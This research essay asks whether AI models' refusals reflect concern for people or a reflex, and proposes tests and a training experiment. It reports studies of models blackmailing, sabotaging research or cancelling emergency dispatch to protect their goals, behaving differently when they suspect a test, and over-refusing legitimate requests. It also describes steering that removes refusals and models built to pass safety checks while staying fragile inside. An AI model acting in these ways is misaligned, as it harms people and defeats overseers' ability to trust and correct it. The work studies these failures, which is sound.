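Successful retraining therefore doesn't belong on the list of bypasses. The retrained model complies while its harm signal is active, but it is no longer the same model, so its compliance doesn't show whether the original cared about harm. That a model can lose its refusals and keep its harm signal is also weak evidence that it never cared. If knowing about harm and caring about it are different things, someone with enough control over a mind should be able to remove one and leave the other.

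A model can resist retraining for reasons unrelated to concern about harm, so the ease of undoing coupling is not a reliable measure of that concern. When Chua and colleagues ran the same attack on RepBend, its success rate stayed at zero, but only because RepBend refuses nearly everything. Judged by resistance to retraining, RepBend would have the most deeply rooted concern of the models they compared, yet it would probably refuse to help the parent whose child has swallowed tablets.

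Models retrained to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes begin to behave badly in many others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests that this may happen because such training acts on a representation of refusal that all kinds of harm share, whereas the model represents the harms themselves more separately. If so, a model's good conduct over bombs, fraud and abuse may depend on one common link to refusal, and retraining on a few examples of any one of them could weaken that link for all. That would somewhat favor the reflex reading, because the model's recognition of each harm would have little influence on its conduct except through that link.

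## Conduct that would tell concern from a reflex

Most tests of defenses built on a model's internal sense of harm record whether the model refuses or complies. Concern for people, unlike a refusal reflex, should also affect conduct that has little to do with refusing.

Suppose an AI agent works for a company that manages apartment buildings. The agent must pick a day to cut the power to one building for six hours so that an electrician can replace the wiring. A tenant on the fourth floor breathes with the help of an oxygen machine that plugs into the wall. Nobody has asked the agent to do anything forbidden. The table lists what the agent would do if it cared about the tenant, and what result would count against concern.

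| Conduct | In the power cut | Result that would count against concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out whether someone will be hurt | Reads the tenant notes before picking a day | It checks no more often when people are at risk than when only money is |
| Choosing a safer way to help | Arranges a backup battery, then books the work | It books the work as planned or drops the task |
| Counting the harm of refusing | Sees that the old wiring could start a fire | It calls off the work however dangerous the wiring is |
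| Weighing severity | Takes more trouble over the oxygen machine than over a full freezer | It takes the same trouble over both |
| Repairing damage | Learns of the tenant after the cut, calls her and gets the power back on | It apologizes or stops work, and leaves her without power |
| Acting this way when harm is never named | Does all this when the only clue is an invoice for oxygen tubing | It does so only when a note says that she is in danger |

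A single good result would prove little, because an agent that reads the tenant notes may read everything. That is why the first row compares risk to people with risk to money. The test can also vary the danger. Suppose that 1 building in 50 houses somebody who depends on powered equipment, and that a six-hour cut gives that person a 10% chance of death or permanent injury. On the scale from the swallowed-tablets case, where a certain death or permanent injury counts as 100 points, cutting the power without checking has an expected injury of 0.02 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.2 points. In sheltered housing where half the buildings have such a tenant, the expected injury is 5 points. An agent that gives weight to injury should check more often in the second case, even if the task and its wording are otherwise the same.

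The other rows need similar care. Models can learn to attach a helpline number to any worrying message, so offering a safer way to help counts as evidence of concern only if it fits the danger. An agent may repair damage to avoid blame, so some scenarios should let it hide its mistake or make the damage somebody else's fault. It may also protect a tenant only because her death would be bad for the company, like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business. In some versions, protecting her should therefore cost the company money and bring it no credit.

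Developers could train a separate reflex for each row of the table. But the more a model shows this conduct in situations its training never covered, the less plausible it is that a collection of reflexes explains it.

### Severity and the harm of refusing

Most of the available evidence comes from models without a defense built on their internal sense of harm, so it gives a baseline but can't show what such a defense adds. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could protect only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harmful acts ranged from sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Every goal was paired with every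 act, for a total of 252 conflicts.

To measure how severe the model considered each act, they asked it to compare the acts two at a time. They then gave each act *j* a severity *v*ⱼ, chosen so that the probability of the model judging *j* worse than *k* was approximately

1 / (1 + e^−(*v*ⱼ − *v*ₖ)).

An act one unit above another would be judged worse about 73% of the time. This single scale gave the right direction for 98% of the pairs. They built a scale of importance for the goals in the same way, by asking which loss was worse, and used both scales to predict how strongly the model leaned toward the harmful act in each conflict:

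lean toward harm ≈ α + β₁ · importance − β₂ · severity.

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Severity alone explained 30%, and importance alone 23%.

So this model does weigh severity, at least when somebody spells out the choice. Adding the category of the act, such as deception or coercion, raised the explained variation only to 59%. If the model were reacting only to types of misconduct, the category should have mattered more, so this is some evidence against the simplest version of the reflex reading. But the severity scale came from the model's own judgments, and the model may partly rank acts by how strictly developers forbid them. The researchers put leaking a company's model weights in their top tier, although that need not injure anyone. When they fitted a separate value for each goal and each act, the explained variation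 rose to 81%, so a good deal of the choice depends on something other than these two scales.

The importance scale partly reflects the harm of refusing, because refusing sometimes meant that people would die. The model ranked short delays near the bottom and mass death near the top, and it leaned further toward the harmful act when the goal was more important. We would expect a model that cares about harm to do the same when it could save a hundred lives by sending a false notice about an office computer service. But other goals protected only the model's continued use or its employer's projects. A better test would compare goals that the model ranks as equally important, only some of which protect people.

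One result is hard to reconcile with steady concern. The researchers turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and varied only the form of the answer. The model chose the harmful act 37.5% of the time when it had to pick one of two labels, 47.8% when it described its next step in a sentence, and 73.8% when it had to call a software tool. The people in the scenarios stood to lose the same amount each time, so someone who cared about them would not be more willing to cancel an ambulance by calling a tool than by writing a sentence.

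Jaipersaud and Creager also put these conflicts into a simulated mailbox, with 1,880 runs for each of three versions. When the prompt stated that the harmful act was the only way to save the goal, 45.3% of runs ended in harm. That fell to 25.4% when the relevant messages were open but the model had to infer which action would save its goal, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

The last number offers little reassurance, because in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful act nor declined it, and about one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. The middle version doesn't show what a model does when harm is never named, because the model had to infer how to protect its goal, not that somebody would get hurt. It may have done less harm because it missed the opportunity. The agents in *SEAM* that never opened the crucial email are closer to a test of unnamed harm,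 and they did badly.

Researchers would also need to sort the unresolved runs before counting them as evidence for or against concern. These include runs where the agent ran out of ideas, but may also include runs where it found a third option or asked a manager for help, as a caring agent might.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Refusing also has a downside when a user is trying to get around a rule that treats them unjustly. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule, then sent them to 18 configurations of models from seven families. In most of the requests, the rule did not deserve to be obeyed, for example because an illegitimate authority had imposed it or a landlord enforced it selectively. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. An automated check kept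 only cases in which a reasonable person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. A smaller control group involved fair rules.

The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones. These figures include requests for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to break into a computer system. Without those requests, the rates were about 40% and 7%. The models were somewhat sensitive to whether a rule deserved obedience, but they still declined most requests that posed no separate danger.

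We would expect roughly this from a reflex against rule-breaking in general. But Pattison and colleagues count a reply as a refusal whenever it left the user unable to do what they had asked about, and some of the 75.4% of replies counted this way offered sympathy, legal routes or another plan. A friend who cared about a tenant might well suggest a tenants' union before a way around the lease, so some of these replies may be the safer help we would expect from concern. To find out, we would have to judge whether the alternatives would have worked.

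Pattison and colleagues also argue that the models often recognized that a rule was bad and refused anyway. This would be the DAN case in reverse, because the model would register a reason to help but the reason would have no effect on what it does. The language model that graded the replies judged that 57.5% of the replies to requests about bad rules examined the case against the rule. That figure is probably too high, because two human reviewers found that the grader credited replies with this reasoning too readily, while its negative verdicts were 96% reliable. In more of the refusals than the figure suggests, the model may never have considered whether the rule was fair.

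A model that helps more often doesn't necessarily have better judgment. Grok-4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, the highest share, but it also helped with 33.5% of those about fair ones. The gap of 24.5 points is only slightly larger than the average of about 20.

Coupling could increase or reduce blind refusal, depending on the labels. If a developer labels requests to evade rules as harmful, the model learns to refuse the journalist as well as the fraudster. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest wouldn't reveal this, because the journalist really is asking to break a rule.

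### A change of character

A kind person playing a murderer on stage will still call an ambulance if somebody in the front row collapses. Similarly, if concern about harm belongs to the model itself, it should persist when the model plays a different character.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, ran a related test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed each model to be compliant, then to be the opposite, and took the difference between the average activations as a "compliant persona" direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the model answered 313 forbidden requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69% to 31.9%. But only 42.2% of Llama's replies complied with the request, while 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

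The researchers wanted to know whether the persona direction stops the model from computing a refusal or from expressing one. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona direction is added at layer 20, left Llama's refusals at 2.6%. Adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. Ablating the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, which is unsurprising because it removes what the researchers had just added at that layer. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had processed the activations by then. Ablating the persona direction there still brought refusals back to 85.9%, while ablating a random direction left them at 1.6%.

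Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend on something that happens after the refusal signal forms. HARC trains later layers of the same Llama model, so a coupled model might resist this kind of steering better. But steering might also suppress its new refusals in the same way, and only a test on a coupled model would show which happens.

Zhong and Li changed the models' activations and didn't ask the models to play a character. The direction may represent compliance more than a character. But a small change of role in the prompt can also matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name made no difference to the patients who might have benefited from the research, so the result counts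 against concern in the underlying model, though it leaves open whether the Claude character has some.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic were trying to reduce this sort of misbehavior. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was given a goal and could protect it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

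In a new set of replies to the same kind of scenario, the assistant again behaved well, but it also discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on the best version of these replies reduced the rate to about 3%. Both sets showed good conduct, so the difference in results must come from how the replies were written, most likely from the explanations.

In the most efficient training set, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Without that step, the trained model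 misbehaved 19% of the time.

This differs from coupling most in its breadth. Training directly on scenarios like those in the test raised test scores but did not improve results on a separate automated audit of the model's behavior. The model trained to give advice improved on both. Advising a user about a dilemma is quite unlike declining to blackmail an engineer, so the advice training seems to have taught something more general than a response to one kind of scenario.

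Whether it taught concern for people is less clear. The instructions used to produce the best test-like replies stressed honesty, following established rules and leaving final decisions to humans. Kutasov and colleagues also print an advice-trained model's reasoning as it decides not to blackmail an engineer over an affair. The model rejects blackmail because it is manipulative, breaches privacy and is something only an untrustworthy AI would do. It says very little about how the threat would affect the engineer. One excerpt is limited evidence, but this model sounds more like Lillehammer's woman at the party, who does right by her husband because it is right, than like someone worried about him.

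*Claude's Constitution* sets a higher standard than that, though a developer might be content without it. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that they generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, and that by good values they mean genuine care together with the practical wisdom to act on it. They worry that a narrow rule can affect how a model sees itself. A model that must always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. The same worry applies to a model trained to apologize whenever its harm reading is high. They also write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so the harm of refusing counts too.

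Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which announced the document, adds that models need to understand the reasons for good behavior to exercise judgment in new situations. Both texts leave room for rules. Askell and colleagues keep a few absolute prohibitions and think rules make most sense where mistakes would do great harm or where people have an incentive to manipulate the model. Both conditions apply to requests for help with a bomb, so a model that cared about people might still be safer with a reflex against bomb-making.

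All this describes what Anthropic hopes for. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are the evidence that training can move a model in that direction. Their colleague Jack Lindsey is less optimistic about how far it moves. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

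The two positions are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many training sets, and several generalized badly. The advice conversations were the best of these, and the tests covered three temptations and one audit. The researchers also found signs that the change was incomplete. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

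Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, give some reason for more optimism. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a failure researchers already knew how to measure. Concern would have to carry over much further, such as from declining to blackmail someone to noticing an invoice for oxygen tubing.

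### What good conduct can hide

A model that suspects a test may do what it thinks the testers want. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. They could still have found it suspicious, because few real inboxes contain both a plan to shut down the AI and evidence that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do, so an artificial setting can make conduct look worse as well as better.

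Reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is less useful than it used to be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model can presumably also recognize a test without mentioning it.

The power-cut scenario has some advantages here because it looks like routine work, with no villain and no obvious temptation. Testers could also run it three times: once unchanged, once with a note that the company will review every step, and once with a note that nobody will look at the records. If the agent protects the tenant only when it expects a review, something other than her safety is motivating it.

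A second difficulty would remain even if no model ever suspected anything. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that behave safely but are fragile inside. They took three small open models with ordinary safety training and trained a copy of each to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use, but to comply when they added a small fixed vector to its activations at one middle layer. The vector was 6% of the typical length of the activations at that layer.

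On plain harmful requests, the altered copies behaved at least as safely as the originals. A classifier trained on the originals' activations to separate refusals from compliance also failed to distinguish the altered copies from the originals. But small internal pushes, found by searching for ones that would make each model comply, worked on 54%, 86% and 82% of prompts for the altered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, compared with 3%, 9% and 48% for the originals. Random pushes of the same size worked on at most 12%. Further training on harmful examples also broke the altered models sooner, after 5 steps instead of 10 to 25.

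Jiang and colleagues use the term *audit gap* for the difference between what ordinary tests can certify and what such interventions reveal. They present their models as proof that the gap can exist, not that it is common. Of four publicly released safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a statistically clear weakness of this kind. It complied with 16 of 60 prompts after a small push, compared with 8 after a random push.

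As with the drugged soup carrier, fragility doesn't prove indifference. But the altered models show that training aimed at a test can produce the right conduct on that test from very different internal states. Good conduct is therefore weak evidence of concern if the developer trained for exactly that conduct. The advice-trained model's results are stronger evidence than those of the model trained on copies of the test, because the advice training was about something else.

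### An experiment

An experiment could compare coupling with training on reasons by making five copies of one safety-trained model. All five would be trained on the same ordinary conversations and refusal examples, so that the effect of ordinary refusal training isn't attributed to coupling. Four would then receive additional training.

| Copy | Additional training |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | None |
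| Coupling | The loss that raises the harm and refusal readings together on harmful prompts |
| Conduct only | Dilemmas with good advice and no explanation |
| Rule reasons | The same dilemmas and advice, explaining which principle is at stake |
| Person reasons | The same dilemmas and advice, explaining who would be hurt and how badly |

Comparing the last two copies would test whether it matters what the reasons are about, a question Kutasov and colleagues left open. The researchers would adjust the amount of training until all five copies refused about equally often, both on plainly harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful. Otherwise a copy might do well only because it was more cautious.

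The test would use workplace tasks like the power cut, written by people who hadn't seen the training data. Together, the tasks would cover all six kinds of conduct in the table at the start, and none would call for a plain refusal. Each task would have two versions, one that puts a person at risk and one that puts only property at risk. The score would be the rate of protective conduct in the first version minus the rate in the second. An agent that reads the notes in 50% of the tasks with a person at risk and 45% of those with only property at risk would score 5 points. One that reads them in 40% and 10% would score 30, showing more sign of concern even though it checks less often overall. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the test would need about 290 tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting even a simple difference between rates of 20% and 30%.

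If coupling produces only a reflex, the coupled copy should score about the same as the baseline, and perhaps abandon more tasks with a stock apology. A copy that had gained concern should check who might be harmed and find safer ways to finish the job more often than the baseline, including on tasks with no stated danger. The first outcome seems more likely, because the coupling loss trains refusal on labeled requests and doesn't reward checking for harm or finding safer methods.

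Even if the coupled copy scored well, the harm signal might not be the reason. To check, the researchers could delete the harm direction from its activations during the tasks and, as a control, delete a random direction in a separate run. If the agent stopped protecting people only when the harm direction was deleted, the signal would be doing more than triggering refusals. The researchers could also have both copies repeat the tasks while playing a ruthless manager, and apply small internal perturbations like those Jiang and colleagues used, to see which copy's good conduct disappears first.

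The results on severity and repair would be especially informative for the two copies trained on reasons. A copy that had learned only to reason carefully about principles might be good at finding safer ways to help but treat the freezer and the oxygen machine much alike. If only the person-reasons copy took more trouble over the oxygen machine than the freezer, that would show that the content of the reasons matters. If that copy checked the notes but did nothing for a tenant whose power was already off, it would seem to have learned some good habits from advice about future choices, but not a concern that also applies after a mistake.

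Developers can combine the two methods, so a sixth copy could receive both coupling and person reasons. Coupling might make it harder to jailbreak without affecting the rest of its conduct. But coupling lowers the harm reading on prompts labeled harmless, and a developer would surely give that label to a request to schedule electrical work. If the sixth copy read the tenant notes less often than the copy trained on person reasons alone, coupling would have weakened a signal the agent needed to protect the tenant.
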